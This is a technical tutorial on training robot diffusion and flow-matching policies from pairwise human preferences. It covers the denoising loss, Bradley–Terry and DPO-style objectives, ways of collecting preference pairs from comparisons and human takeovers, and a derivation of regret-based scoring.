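# Training diffusion-model policies directly from pairwise human preferences

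## Diffusion policies, pairwise preferences and why they are hard to combine

A diffusion policy is a controller, usually for a robot, that generates actions by starting from random noise and removing it in a series of small steps that depend on the robot's current sensor readings. Engineers usually train such a policy on recordings of people doing the task, and the policy reproduces what is in the recordings, including unwanted habits. One remedy is to show people pairs of behaviours, ask which is better, and adjust the policy to fit the answers. Direct preference training does this without first fitting a separate model of what people prefer. The technique comes from work on language models and requires the probability of an action under the policy, which is very hard to compute for a diffusion policy.

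Suppose a robot arm carries a cup across a table with a box in the way. The arm can deliver the cup by passing the box on the left or the right, and about half of the recorded demonstrations go each way. The user works at the right-hand side of the table and wants the arm to keep left, but nothing in the recordings marks the left-hand route as better.

At each environment step $t$, the controller receives a state $s_t$, which here contains the angles of the arm's joints and the positions of the cup and box. (A camera image is an observation from which the state must be inferred, but papers often use the two terms interchangeably.) The controller then outputs an action $a_t$, a short list of numbers such as the gripper's next target position. A policy $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is a probability distribution over actions for each state, where $\theta$ denotes the adjustable weights of the neural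 network that represents it. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots$. A segment $\sigma$ is a continuous part of a trajectory, such as the second or two in which the arm moves around the box.

### Why a simple policy drives into the box

The oldest way to imitate demonstrations is regression. The network outputs one action per state, and training minimises the squared distance between that action and the demonstrated one. The squared error is lowest when the output is the average of the demonstrated actions. If half the demonstrations steer the gripper 10 cm to the left of the box's centre and half steer it 10 cm to the right, the average steers it straight at the box's centre.

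A Gaussian policy outputs a bell curve over actions instead of a single action, but it has the same problem because a bell curve has only one peak. Fitted to these demonstrations, the curve centres on the box with a standard deviation of 10 cm, so the most probable action is one that no demonstrator took. Distributions with several separate peaks are called multimodal. In *Forward KL Regularized Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Policies*, Shan, Fan and colleagues (2024) give the limited ability of Gaussian policies to represent such distributions as one reason for using diffusion models instead.

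### Making an action out of noise

Diffusion models became popular as image generators. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) developed the version that most diffusion policies build on. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) adapted it to robots by having the model output actions instead of images and giving every denoising step the robot's observations as an extra input.

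Training begins by spoiling good data. Take a demonstrated action $a$ and the state $s$ in which it occurred, pick a noise level $k$ at random between 1 and $K$, draw Gaussian noise $\epsilon$, and mix the two:

$$a^k=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}\,a+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_k$ comes from a fixed schedule and falls from almost 1 at $k=1$ to almost 0 at $k=K$. A small $k$ leaves the action nearly intact, and at $k=K$ hardly anything of it survives. (With the schedule that Ho and colleagues used for images, where $K$ was 1,000, less than one per cent of the original signal's amplitude remains at the end.) The network $\epsilon_\theta$ then receives the noisy action, the state and the noise level, and has to predict the noise that went in. The training loss is the average squared error of that prediction:

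$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{diff}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a),\,k,\,\epsilon}\left[\left\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(a^k,s,k)\right\|^2\right]$$

The squared error for a particular action is its denoising error. Much of direct preference training uses it as a rough measure of the action's probability, with a lower error indicating a more likely action. A network trained on the demonstrations should be better at separating noise from actions that resemble them than from actions that don't. Ho and colleagues also showed that a weighted sum of denoising errors over all noise levels gives, up to terms that matter little in training, an upper bound on the negative log-probability of the data. They then dropped the weights, as in the loss above, because this produced much better images, although it made the bound slightly worse (3.75 bits per dimension, against 3.70 with the weights).

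Generating an action runs the process backwards. The policy draws $a^K$ from pure Gaussian noise and then, for $k=K, K-1, \dots, 1$, computes

$$a^{k-1}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_k}}\left(a^k-\frac{1-\alpha_k}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}}\,\epsilon_\theta(a^k,s,k)\right)+\sigma_k z$$

where $\alpha_k=\bar\alpha_k/\bar\alpha_{k-1}$, with $\bar\alpha_0=1$, is the schedule's factor for that one step, $z$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $\sigma_k$ sets its size. In words: subtract a portion of the predicted noise, rescale, and add a little new noise. The sequence $a^K, a^{K-1}, \dots, a^0$ is the denoising chain, and $a^0$ is the action that the robot executes.

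This avoids the averaging problem even though the loss is again a squared error. As *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) explains, the ideal network predicts the average noise given the current noisy action. Near the start of the chain, that action could have come from a leftward or a rightward demonstration, so the prediction points somewhere between the two. The random starting point and the noise added at each step move the sample slightly to one side. Once the sample is further to the left at a lower noise level, it is far more likely to have come from a leftward demonstration. The average is then mostly over leftward demonstrations, and the remaining steps refine the details. If the policy has learned the demonstrations faithfully, the arm passes on the left in about half of many runs from the same state.

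Diffusion policies usually predict an action chunk, a short run of consecutive actions, and the robot carries out part of it before the policy reads the sensors again and predicts a new chunk. In the example of the arm and the box, a policy that drew each action independently could pick left at one step and right at the next, and the gripper would jitter in front of the obstacle. A long chunk keeps the robot to one plan but makes it slow to react when something moves. Chi and colleagues found that executing 8 steps before replanning worked best on most of their tasks. They also cut computing time by training with 100 denoising steps and generating with 10, using a sampler that skips noise levels, which reduced the delay to 0.1 seconds on an ordinary graphics card.

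### Whether the two routes are really there

The early evidence for multimodality looked strong. Chi and colleagues tested their diffusion policy on Push-T, a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target and can approach the block from the left or the right. In a state where both approaches work, the policy took each about equally often and stuck to its choice within an attempt. Of the three older methods tested for comparison, two were biased towards one side and the third failed to commit to either. Across 15 tasks, the diffusion policy improved success rates by an average of 46.9% over the previous best methods.

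*Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) disputes the usual explanation for such gains. The paper tests flow-matching policies, close relatives of diffusion policies that learn a velocity field carrying noise to an action and typically need fewer steps. *Flowing With Purpose* (2026) describes this formulation as the new state of the art in manipulation. Pan and colleagues gave plain regression the same network architectures as the flow policies and compared the two on 28 benchmarks. Regression did about as well on nearly all of them, with gaps mainly on tasks that demand high precision. They also sampled repeatedly from the flow policy in a symmetrical Push-T state, and every sample went to the same side. If the policy had learned two routes, averaging its samples would have steered it between them, but replacing each sampled action with the mean of 64 samples lowered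 success only slightly, from 0.97 to 0.95 on Push-T and from 0.80 to 0.76 on a tool-hanging task.

Their explanation is that demonstrations are sparse. Two people rarely face almost exactly the same observation and do opposite things, so the network can learn a sharp switch instead of two options, such as going left if the cup starts a centimetre further left and right otherwise. They grant that where the data hold two behaviours at the same state, a generative policy can learn both while regression collapses to the middle. The two Push-T results need not contradict each other, since the policies and the training differed, but it matters for preference training whether a policy has learned both behaviours. If it already passes on both sides, training only needs to shift the odds, but if it always goes right from a given state, it produces no leftward examples to reinforce, and those must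 come from somewhere else. Running the pretrained policy a few dozen times from one state before collecting any preferences should show which case applies.

### Turning "left is better" into numbers

Suppose the user watches two clips, one of the arm passing on the left and one of it passing on the right, and picks the left. The clips then form a preference pair, with a preferred segment $\sigma^+$ and a rejected segment $\sigma^-$. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found comparisons easier for people to give than scores in some domains and just as useful for learning. Comparisons also work for behaviour that a person can recognise but not demonstrate.

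People are not perfectly consistent, so nearly all methods treat the answer as a matter of chance. The Bradley–Terry model gives each option a score $u$ and assumes that the probability of preferring one to the other is

$$P(\sigma^+\succ\sigma^-)=\frac{\exp u(\sigma^+)}{\exp u(\sigma^+)+\exp u(\sigma^-)}=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\left[u(\sigma^+)-u(\sigma^-)\right]\right)}$$

If the left-hand pass scores 2 and the right-hand pass scores 1, the model predicts that the user picks the left with probability $1/(1+e^{-1})\approx 0.73$. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same probability, because only the difference matters. Chess Elo ratings likewise use the difference between two players' ratings to predict how often one beats the other. The formula doesn't specify what the score measures, and the methods differ mainly in what they use as the score.

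Christiano and colleagues scored each segment by summing a reward for each of its steps, which led to the two-stage method of reward learning plus RL (reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error towards a higher total reward). Three processes run at the same time: the policy acts and updates itself to collect more of the predicted reward, people compare pairs of segments from its recent behaviour, and a reward network trains on the comparisons so that its Bradley–Terry probabilities match the answers. With about an hour of human feedback, the method taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task with no obvious reward formula. Lai and colleagues list the drawbacks of the RL stage: every update needs fresh behaviour from the current policy, training can be unstable, several large networks have to run together, and the policy can exploit errors in the reward network,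 scoring well on it while doing something people dislike. For a physical arm, collecting fresh behaviour also means hours of movement around real boxes and cups.

Direct preference training needs neither a reward network nor trial and error. It scores each option by how probable the policy makes it, usually relative to a frozen copy called the reference policy. A short derivation shows that this score can stand in for a reward. Training then becomes ordinary classification. For each pair, the loss falls as the policy raises the probability of the leftward pass relative to the rightward one, and the recorded pairs can be reused without moving the arm. Researchers developed the idea for language models, later adapted it to image diffusion models, and have only recently applied it to robots, according to *NeurRAFT* (2026). *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object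 Manipulation* (2026) reports that its use in robotic manipulation was still limited in early 2026.

### The missing probability

All of this presupposes that one can ask the policy how probable a given action is. A language model answers at once, since the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities it assigns to each successive word. A Gaussian policy answers too: put the action into the formula for the bell curve. With a diffusion policy, the same action could have come out of countless denoising chains, and its probability is the total over all of them:

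$$\pi_\theta(a^0\mid s)=\int p(a^K)\prod_{k=1}^{K}p_\theta(a^{k-1}\mid a^k,s)\;da^1\cdots da^K$$

Each factor inside the integral is easy to compute, because a single denoising step is a Gaussian with a known centre and width, but the integral as a whole is hard. For a chunk of 16 actions with 7 numbers each and 100 denoising steps, it runs over 11,200 unobserved quantities. Drawing chains at random and counting those that end at the action in question doesn't help, since practically none do. Nor can we simply sample only the chains that end there, because the sampler runs from noise to action, and Lai and colleagues point out that fixing its endpoint in advance gives a distribution over chains that in general has no closed form. If the preferred pass came from a person steering the arm by hand, no denoising chain produced it.

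Ordinary imitation learning involves the same integral but doesn't need to compute it. It only has to make demonstrated actions more probable, so it can use the denoising loss to raise a lower bound on their log-probability, which must stay above that bound. Preference training also has to make the rejected action less probable, and lowering the bound doesn't ensure this, because the bound can fall while the probability stays the same. Shan and colleagues identify this difference in sign as the reason the usual simplification fails for the preference loss. The workarounds either keep a record of the chain or replace the exact probability with an approximation, and each has its own drawbacks.

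Preference training is more complicated for robots than for image generators because an image model runs one denoising chain, while a robot policy runs a new one for each action. *DIA* (2026) sets out this nested structure explicitly. At environment step $t$, the policy takes $K$ denoising steps to produce one action, the arm executes it, the world moves to a new state, and the next chain starts from fresh noise. In *RoDiF*, Vatsa, Xie and Jin (2026) argue that preference methods built for images do not account for this structure because they leave out the environment between one chain and the next.

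Environment steps and denoising steps can be merged into a single sequence. *Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization* (2024) treats every denoising step as a decision, so an episode becomes one series of decisions, each with a Gaussian probability that can be computed. However, the textbook survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that this series is very long. A Push-T episode lasts up to 300 environment steps. At 8 steps per chunk, that makes 38 denoising chains, or 380 decisions with 10 denoising steps per chain and 3,800 with 100. The user watching the arm gives one answer for the whole pass, "left was better", and training has to spread that answer over all of these decisions, although the first few denoising steps of a single chunk may have determined which side of the box the arm took.

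## Collecting and labelling the preference pairs

Before training, developers have to decide how much behaviour each comparison includes, where that behaviour comes from, and who or what judges it. These choices determine how precisely an answer such as "left was better" identifies the actions that need to change.

### How much behaviour to compare

Whole trajectories are the easiest to judge, because the user sees how each attempt ended. They are also slow to watch, and the user's choice reveals little about individual actions. Direct preference training usually scores a trajectory by adding up the log-probabilities of its actions, so it favours every action in the preferred trajectory over every action in the other. If the arm gripped a cup clumsily in the preferred trajectory, training reinforces the clumsy grip too. Such accidents should average out, but only over many pairs.

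Shorter segments narrow down which actions the preference depends on, but they omit what happened next. If a clip stops just before the box, the user has to guess whether the arm got past it. A single action gives the most specific signal but shows a viewer almost nothing, since it lasts 20 milliseconds on a robot that receives 50 commands per second. Even an action chunk may last only a second. The studies below that use pairs this short get them from corrections instead of having people compare clips.

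Annotators can also compare single states. In *FDPP* (Chen, Jha and colleagues, 2025), an annotator looks at two camera images from the policy's attempts and picks one or declares a tie. This should be quick, but a still image contains no action, so there is no action whose probability training could raise directly. Chen and colleagues therefore learn a reward from the comparisons and train the policy with RL, scoring each action chunk by the states it leads to.

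In *FlowPRO*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a method that contrasts action chunks state by state. On a real two-armed robot, it succeeded 3 to 7 percentage points more often than trajectory-wise preference optimisation (TPO), which contrasts whole trajectories. The researchers argue that a long trajectory dilutes the signal for each state, and that whole trajectories use so much memory that training has to skip some states. However, TPO as they describe it also lacks a safeguard that their own loss contains, so part of the gap may come from the loss.

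### Where the behaviour comes from

The cheapest source is an existing dataset. Shan and colleagues reused one that Hejna and colleagues had built for contrastive preference learning, an earlier direct method that Shan and colleagues tested with a Gaussian policy. It covers six tasks from MetaWorld, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm opens drawers, presses buttons and so on. For each task, an agent that succeeded about half the time recorded 2,500 episodes of 250 steps, which makes 625,000 steps. The preference pairs consist of 64-step segments drawn at random from these episodes, and there are two versions:

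- The "2.5k dense" set has 2,500 segments and compares every segment with every other, which gives about 3.1 million pairs.
- The "20k sparse" set has 20,000 segments and uses each in only one comparison, which gives 10,000 pairs.

The dense set thus contains fewer segments but some 300 times as many comparisons. At ten seconds per answer, a person working nonstop would need almost a year to label it, against 28 hours for the sparse set. A computer can label it at once by scoring each segment and comparing the scores, but then the 3.1 million answers contain no more information than a ranking of 2,500 segments. Shan and colleagues got similar results from the two sets on most tasks. Success rates differed by less than four percentage points on bin picking, button pressing, door opening and drawer opening, but on plate sliding the rate was 58.3% with the dense set and 66.3% with the sparse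 one.

A weakness of training on random segments is that the two in a pair rarely start from the same situation. One clip may show the gripper already at the drawer handle and the other may show it in mid-air. Preferring the first doesn't establish what the arm should do in either position.

The policy's own attempts avoid this if they start from the same state. The motion planner in *NeurRAFT* generates several trajectories for the same scene and starting position, and a program ranks them by their distance from the obstacles. Such attempts also contain the mistakes the policy really makes. *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tried creating rejected actions by adding random noise to the policy's predictions instead. Average success over four simulated tasks fell from 40.5% to 37.0%, while TPO, which used real failures,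 reached 41.5%. The two methods also compared units of different length, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

Human demonstrations can supply behaviour that the policy never produces, but they contain only the preferred half of each pair. *Set-Supervised Diffusion Policy* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) invents a rejected action at a fixed distance from each demonstrated one. This makes the data fit its training procedure, but adds no information about what the robot does wrong.

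### Who or what supplies the label

Papers on this subject often use the term "human preferences" even when no person compared the examples. Shan and colleagues used scripted labels for MetaWorld, although they present their method as a way to align diffusion policies with human intent. A second trained agent estimated each segment's regret, which is the expected reward lost by not taking the best available actions, and the segment with less regret was labelled as preferred. In NeurRAFT, the label comes from the signed clearance, which is the distance to the nearest obstacle and becomes negative when the arm would cut into one. The program computes it from an exact model of the scene that the planner doesn't have when it is in use. Scripts can also label clips by their progress towards a demonstration.

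Scripted labels are useful for research because they are free and repeatable, and anyone can check whether the policy has learned the rule behind them. They are also easier to learn from than human answers, partly because a script applies the same rule every time, whereas people contradict themselves. A script can also use quantities that a viewer can't see, such as regret, which compares an action with the alternatives in the same state. This partly makes up for clips that start from different situations, whereas a person may simply prefer the clip in which the drawer is already half open. A good result with scripted labels therefore shows that the training works when the labels are clean, but not how many answers real users would have to give or whether the policy would do what they wanted.

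| Study | What is compared | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Shan and colleagues | 64-step segments | Script: another agent's regret estimates |
| *NeurRAFT* | Planned trajectories | Script: clearance from obstacles |
| Chen and colleagues | Single states | Human annotator, as the method describes it |
| Xia and colleagues | Single actions, marked good or bad | Human takeovers |
| Wu and colleagues | Action chunks | Human corrections, partly interpolated |
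| Li and colleagues | Action chunks | Simulated teacher in simulation, human takeovers on real robots |

Li and colleagues' simulated teacher compares the robot's action with the optimal one every two steps. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the teacher takes control for 32 steps and then hands it back. Human operators, by contrast, react late and sometimes let go of the controls too early.

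### Turning a takeover into a preference

When a person supervising a robot takes over to correct it, they reveal a preference for their own action over the robot's, without watching any clips. Engineers have long added such corrections to the demonstrations, a procedure called DAgger (dataset aggregation). This trains the policy to imitate the correction but makes no use of the mistake. A pairwise method can learn from both, but it needs a good and a bad action *from the same state*, and by the time the person has taken over, the robot has usually left the state in which it went wrong.

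Xia and colleagues avoid the problem by giving up on pairs. Their policy is a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. An operator watches it work and corrects it with a 3D mouse. The method then marks the last ten actions before each takeover as undesirable and all other actions, including the operator's, as desirable. Each action gets the score $u=\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)$, which is positive if training has made the action more probable than it was under the reference policy. Training then maximises

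$$v(s,a)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,g(u-z_0) & \text{if the action is desirable}\\ \lambda_U\,g(z_0-u) & \text{if it is undesirable}\end{cases}$$

where $g(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model and $z_0$ measures how far the policy as a whole has moved from the reference. A desirable action should thus gain more than this overall shift, and an undesirable one less. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ concentrate training on desirable actions that the policy still gets badly wrong and on undesirable ones that it still comes close to repeating.

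In simulation, with 50 supervised attempts per task, average success rose from 40.5% to 48%, while DAgger reached 39%. On a real robot that had to fit a square part onto a stick, 20 supervised attempts raised success from 65% to 85%. With the stick in new positions, success rose from 25% to 55%. Each real-robot percentage comes from 20 trials, so the rise from 65% to 85% is a difference of four trials.

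The ten-action rule is crude. The real robot's demonstrations ran at 20 actions per second, so ten actions would cover only half a second. If the action that sent our arm to the right-hand side of the box came two seconds before the user reacted, the rule would label it desirable. It is also unclear whether the method would transfer to diffusion policies, which Xia and colleagues leave to future work. They tested only models that output actions as a series of discrete tokens, whose probabilities are easy to compute.

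In Wu and colleagues' method, the operator interrupts the robot when they see an error coming, and the robot rewinds to a moment the operator chooses, just before the faulty behaviour. The robot's actions between that moment and the interruption become the rejected trajectory. A headset then shows the operator the camera image from the earlier moment so that they can put the objects back where they were. From there, the operator steers the robot through the task correctly, and this becomes the preferred trajectory. The method works for objects that can be put back, such as a pen or a plug, but not if the robot has spilled the contents of a cup.

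The two trajectories share only their first state. To create a pair for a later state on the rejected trajectory, the method finds the closest point on the preferred trajectory and constructs a smooth path towards it. The preferred chunk contains 50 actions and lasts one second. Its first 35 actions follow this path, and the other 15 follow the operator's movement. The robot's actual next 50 actions serve as the rejected chunk. Since nobody performed the movement along the constructed path, it could in principle cause a collision. Wu and colleagues therefore don't construct these paths from states in the last second before the interruption, when the robot was closest to a collision, and they report no failures due to the interpolation.

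Their policies are flow-matching policies, so in place of a chunk's exact probability they use the squared error of the predicted velocity, $\ell_\theta(s,a)$, and define the score as $u=\frac{\beta}{2}\left(\ell_{\text{ref}}-\ell_\theta\right)$. With $u^+$ and $u^-$ for the preferred and the rejected chunk, the preference loss is

$$-\log g(u^+-u^-)-\frac{1}{2}\sum_{u\in\{u^+,\,u^-\}}\big[\log g(u)+\log g(-u)\big]$$

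The first term widens the gap between the two chunks' scores. The second is smallest when both scores are zero and keeps them from drifting far from the reference. The full objective adds ordinary imitation of the preferred chunk, with three times the weight of the preference loss. States from the operator's correction have no rejected chunk, so the method uses the same chunk as both preferred and rejected. The first term then has no effect on training, but the other terms still do.

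The researchers tested this on packing cosmetics, capping a pen in mid-air, plugging in a USB connector and filling a pencil case. They collected 30 to 89 trajectory pairs per task in the first of three rounds, and 30 to 43 in each later round. The final policies succeeded in 92% to 99% of attempts, against 80% to 88% for DAgger, with each figure based on 300 attempts. Part of that gain came from drawing most of each training batch from the newest corrections, which does not involve preferences. When DAgger did the same, it reached 85% to 93%, which leaves 4 to 9 points for the rest of the method. *Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA* (2026) describes a larger robot-learning system that uses the same rewinding procedure.

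While the person is in control, Li and colleagues keep the diffusion policy running in the background and record what it would have done. This pairs every human action with a rejected alternative from exactly the same state, so they don't need to rewind or guess when the mistake began. The policy predicts chunks of 16 actions at 10 actions per second, so the operator has to stay in control for at least 1.6 seconds to produce a complete pair.

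They also use the pair differently. An action counts as acceptable if it lies close enough to the human's:

$$\|a-a^+\|\le r\,\|a^+-a^-\|$$

Suppose the person steers the gripper to a point 10 cm from where the policy would have sent it, and that $r=0.1$. Any target within 1 cm of the person's is then acceptable, and a chunk is acceptable if all 16 of its actions are. For each pair, the method generates 16 acceptable chunks by running the last denoising steps and replacing any action that falls outside its tolerance with the person's. It then trains the policy on these chunks with the ordinary denoising loss. The method doesn't need the missing probability, because the rejected action is used only to set the tolerance and no term in the loss lowers its probability. This makes it closer to imitation with a tolerance than to direct preference training. As the policy improves, its actions come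 closer to the person's and the tolerance for new corrections shrinks.

Li and colleagues trained a policy on a real task, pushing a T-shaped object into a U-shaped one, using 50 demonstrations and 40 attempts with corrections. From difficult starting positions, their policy succeeded in 35 of 40 trials, while plain imitation of the same data succeeded in 23. Both methods failed every time when trained on the demonstrations alone. The comparison slightly favours their method because the corrections addressed the mistakes of their own policy. Generating the acceptable chunks took up 38% of the training time.

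In their simulations, adding a standard pairwise loss to imitation lowered average success from 87.8% to 69.1%, while their own method reached 91.8%. They suggest that a pairwise loss only orders two chunks and leaves all the others unconstrained. Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern. After one round on the cosmetics task, imitation alone succeeded in 90% of attempts, imitation plus a plain pairwise loss in 87%, and their full loss in 94%. With objects in places the original demonstrations had not covered, the figures were 75%, 70% and 91%. Even with good pairs of real mistakes and corrections, the rejected half evidently helped only when the loss also limited how far the scores could move.

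### What no label can add

Preference pairs can only teach distinctions that appear in the recorded behaviour. If a policy always passes on the right, the user cannot express a preference for the left. Rare behaviour is almost as hard to use. If the policy goes left in 2 of 100 attempts, only about 4 in 100 randomly drawn pairs show both routes. The agent that recorded the MetaWorld episodes was well suited to producing useful pairs because it had a 50% success rate, so about half of all random pairs of episodes contain one success and one failure. NeurRAFT's preference tuning also depends on the behaviour being available, since it assumes that the planner can already generate safe trajectories but gives them too little probability.

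The preference can be ambiguous even when the recordings include both routes. If every pass on the left is slow, the user's answers fit a preference for slow passes just as well as a preference for the left. Collecting more labels on the same clips won't resolve this, but adding a few slow passes on the right would.

Takeovers help because the person supplies the missing behaviour in the states where the policy fails. In a table-assembly task, Li and colleagues found that 41% of the demonstrated steps went into tightening parts, although the robot usually got stuck elsewhere. The corrections clustered around the difficult insertions, and adding them improved success more than adding a similar amount of new demonstrations. But corrections cover only the states that the current policy reaches. A retrained policy reaches others, which is one reason to collect data in rounds. Repeated rounds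 of comparisons can also steer a policy towards behaviour that was absent at first. An operator who intervenes only when the robot is about to fail leaves no record of which successful route they prefer. To record that preference, the user at the table would have to interrupt rightward passes that were about to deliver the cup safely.

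## Turning preferences into a training objective

Direct preference training uses the policy's own probabilities as scores in the Bradley–Terry model. To justify this, we assume that the user has a reward in mind, work out the best policy for that reward, and solve for the reward in terms of the policy. The derivation applies to any policy whose probabilities we can compute, such as a Gaussian, so it doesn't yet involve denoising.

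### From a reward to a policy and back

Take one decision in state $s$, and let $r(s,a)$ be the reward of action $a$. If the policy only had to maximise its expected reward, it would always take the best action, and its probabilities would show nothing about how good the other actions were. The derivation therefore adds an entropy term, a bonus for keeping the policy's choices spread out, with weight $\rho$:

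$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[r(s,a)-\rho\log\pi(a\mid s)\right]$$

The best policy is then

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\left(r(s,a)/\rho\right)}{Z(s)},\qquad Z(s)=\int\exp\left(r(s,a')/\rho\right)da'$$

Actions with a higher reward get a higher probability, and the difference is sharper when $\rho$ is small. The normalising constant $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to one, and it depends on the state but not on the action.

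To check that this policy is optimal, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(s,a)=\rho\log\pi^*(a\mid s)+\rho\log Z(s)$$

Substituting this into the objective gives $\rho\log Z(s)-\rho\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much one distribution differs from another and is zero only if they are identical. Since the first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, the objective is highest when $\pi=\pi^*$.

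Now suppose the user compares two actions in the same state. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between their rewards, so $\rho\log Z(s)$ cancels. Nobody knows $\pi^*$, but we can adjust the policy $\pi_\theta$ until the preferences it implies match the user's answers. With $g$ for the logistic function, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log g\left(\rho\log\pi_\theta(a^+\mid s)-\rho\log\pi_\theta(a^-\mid s)\right)\right]$$

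Suppose $\rho=0.5$ and the policy makes the preferred action, steering left, four times as likely as steering right. The implied odds of preferring left are $4^{0.5}=2$ to 1, a probability of 0.67. For continuous actions, the same calculation uses probability densities.

If several people judge this pair and 80% choose left, the loss is lowest when the implied odds are 4 to 1, which requires the policy to make left 16 times as likely as right. If everyone chooses left, the loss keeps falling as the probability of steering right approaches zero.

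The loss also does not constrain actions that nobody compared. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three actions, where users compare only the first two and split evenly between them. A policy with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0 has the same loss as one with 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, although the second policy usually takes the third action, which no one compared.

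### Measuring the change from a reference policy

An entropy term favours spreading probability over all possible actions, including absurd ones. A pretrained policy already contains information about which actions are sensible, so we can use it as the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and penalise departures from it instead:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[r(s,a)\right]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

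This penalty is the reverse KL, which averages $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the trained policy's own actions. The same steps as before give

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\exp\left(r(s,a)/\beta\right)}{Z(s)},\qquad r(s,a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}+\beta\log Z(s)$$

where $Z(s)$ is now the normalising constant for this new product. The log-probability in the loss becomes a log-ratio:

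$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log g\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^+\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+\mid s)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^-\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^-\mid s)}\right)\right]$$

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced this loss for language models, where the state is the user's prompt and the action is the whole answer.

Suppose again that the policy makes left four times as likely as right, but that the reference already made it twice as likely, so training has only doubled the ratio. With $\beta=0.5$, the implied odds are $2^{0.5}\approx1.41$ to 1, a probability of 0.59 instead of 0.67. At the start of training the policy and the reference are identical, so every pair gets a probability of 0.5, even if the pretrained policy strongly favours one side.

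Each training step raises the log-probability of the preferred action and lowers that of the rejected one. The size of the update is proportional to one minus the implied preference probability, which is 0.41 in this example. Pairs that the policy orders wrongly therefore have a much larger effect than pairs it already orders correctly by a wide margin. In the experiments reported in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removing this weighting could cause the language model to degenerate.

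*Direct Preference Optimization* proves that using a log-ratio as the reward rules out almost nothing. Adding an amount that depends only on the prompt to a reward changes neither people's choice between two answers nor the best policy. Any reward can be turned into $\beta$ times a log-ratio by adding such an amount. This argument requires that people compare two answers to the same prompt.

### When two segments visit different states

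Robot users usually compare segments, and the natural extension is to add up the log-probabilities of the actions:

$$\log\pi_\theta(\sigma)=\sum_{t}\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

This sum measures how likely the policy is to choose these actions in the given states, but not how likely the environment is to produce those states. Leaving that out doesn't change the log-ratio between the policy and a reference policy, because for a given starting state, the environment's transition probabilities contribute the same factors to both trajectory probabilities.

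The normalising constant $Z$ is a more serious problem. Shan and colleagues treat a segment's actions as one large action conditioned on the segment's states. They write the best policy as $\exp(r(\sigma)/\rho)/Z$ and cancel $Z$ between the two segments. But each set of states needs its own $Z$, and two random clips from the MetaWorld recordings almost never have the same states.

To see what can go wrong, suppose $\rho=0.5$ and the arm is in one of two situations, each with two possible actions that have no later consequences.

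| State | Action | Reward | Probability under the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past the box | Put the cup down gently with the handle facing left | 2 | 0.50 |
| Past the box | Put the cup down gently with the handle facing right | 2 | 0.50 |
| In front of the box | Steer left | 1 | 0.98 |
| In front of the box | Steer right | −1 | 0.02 |

Suppose a user who judges by reward compares a clip of the cup being put down, handle left, with a clip of the arm steering left. The rewards are 2 and 1, so the user prefers the first clip with probability 0.73. If we put the best policy's probabilities into the loss instead of the rewards, the scores differ by $0.5\ln(0.50/0.98)\approx-0.34$, and the implied probability is only 0.42. These scores omit the term $\rho\log Z(s)$, which is 2.35 past the box and 1.01 in front of it.

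Training on this user's answers would therefore move the policy away from the best one. It would favour putting the cup down with the handle facing left because the clip showing it came from a better situation, although facing right is just as good. Adding a reference policy doesn't solve this, because $\beta\log Z(s)$ also depends on the state.

Comparing actions from the same state removes the constant. The takeovers Li and colleagues recorded already have this form. However, an action's immediate reward isn't enough for a robot, since the reward for steering left comes only when the cup arrives. Vatsa and colleagues therefore replace $r(s,a)$ with $Q^*(s,a)$, the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterward. The rest of the derivation stays the same.

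### Scoring segments by regret

Hejna and colleagues handle different states by changing the assumption about what people judge. Let $V^*(s)$ be the total reward to expect from state $s$ under the optimal policy. The advantage of an action is

$$A^*(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$$

and shows how the action compares with optimal behaviour from the same state. A segment's regret is the sum of its advantages with the sign reversed. Contrastive preference learning assumes that people tend to prefer the segment with less regret, whatever situation it started from.

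This assumption fits the earlier derivation neatly. In entropy-regularised control, the policy earns the entropy bonus at every step, and the best policy is $\exp(Q^*(s,a)/\rho)/Z(s)$. The value of the state, including future bonuses, turns out to be exactly $V^*(s)=\rho\log Z(s)$. Subtracting it from $Q^*$ gives

$$A^*(s,a)=\rho\log\pi^*(a\mid s)$$

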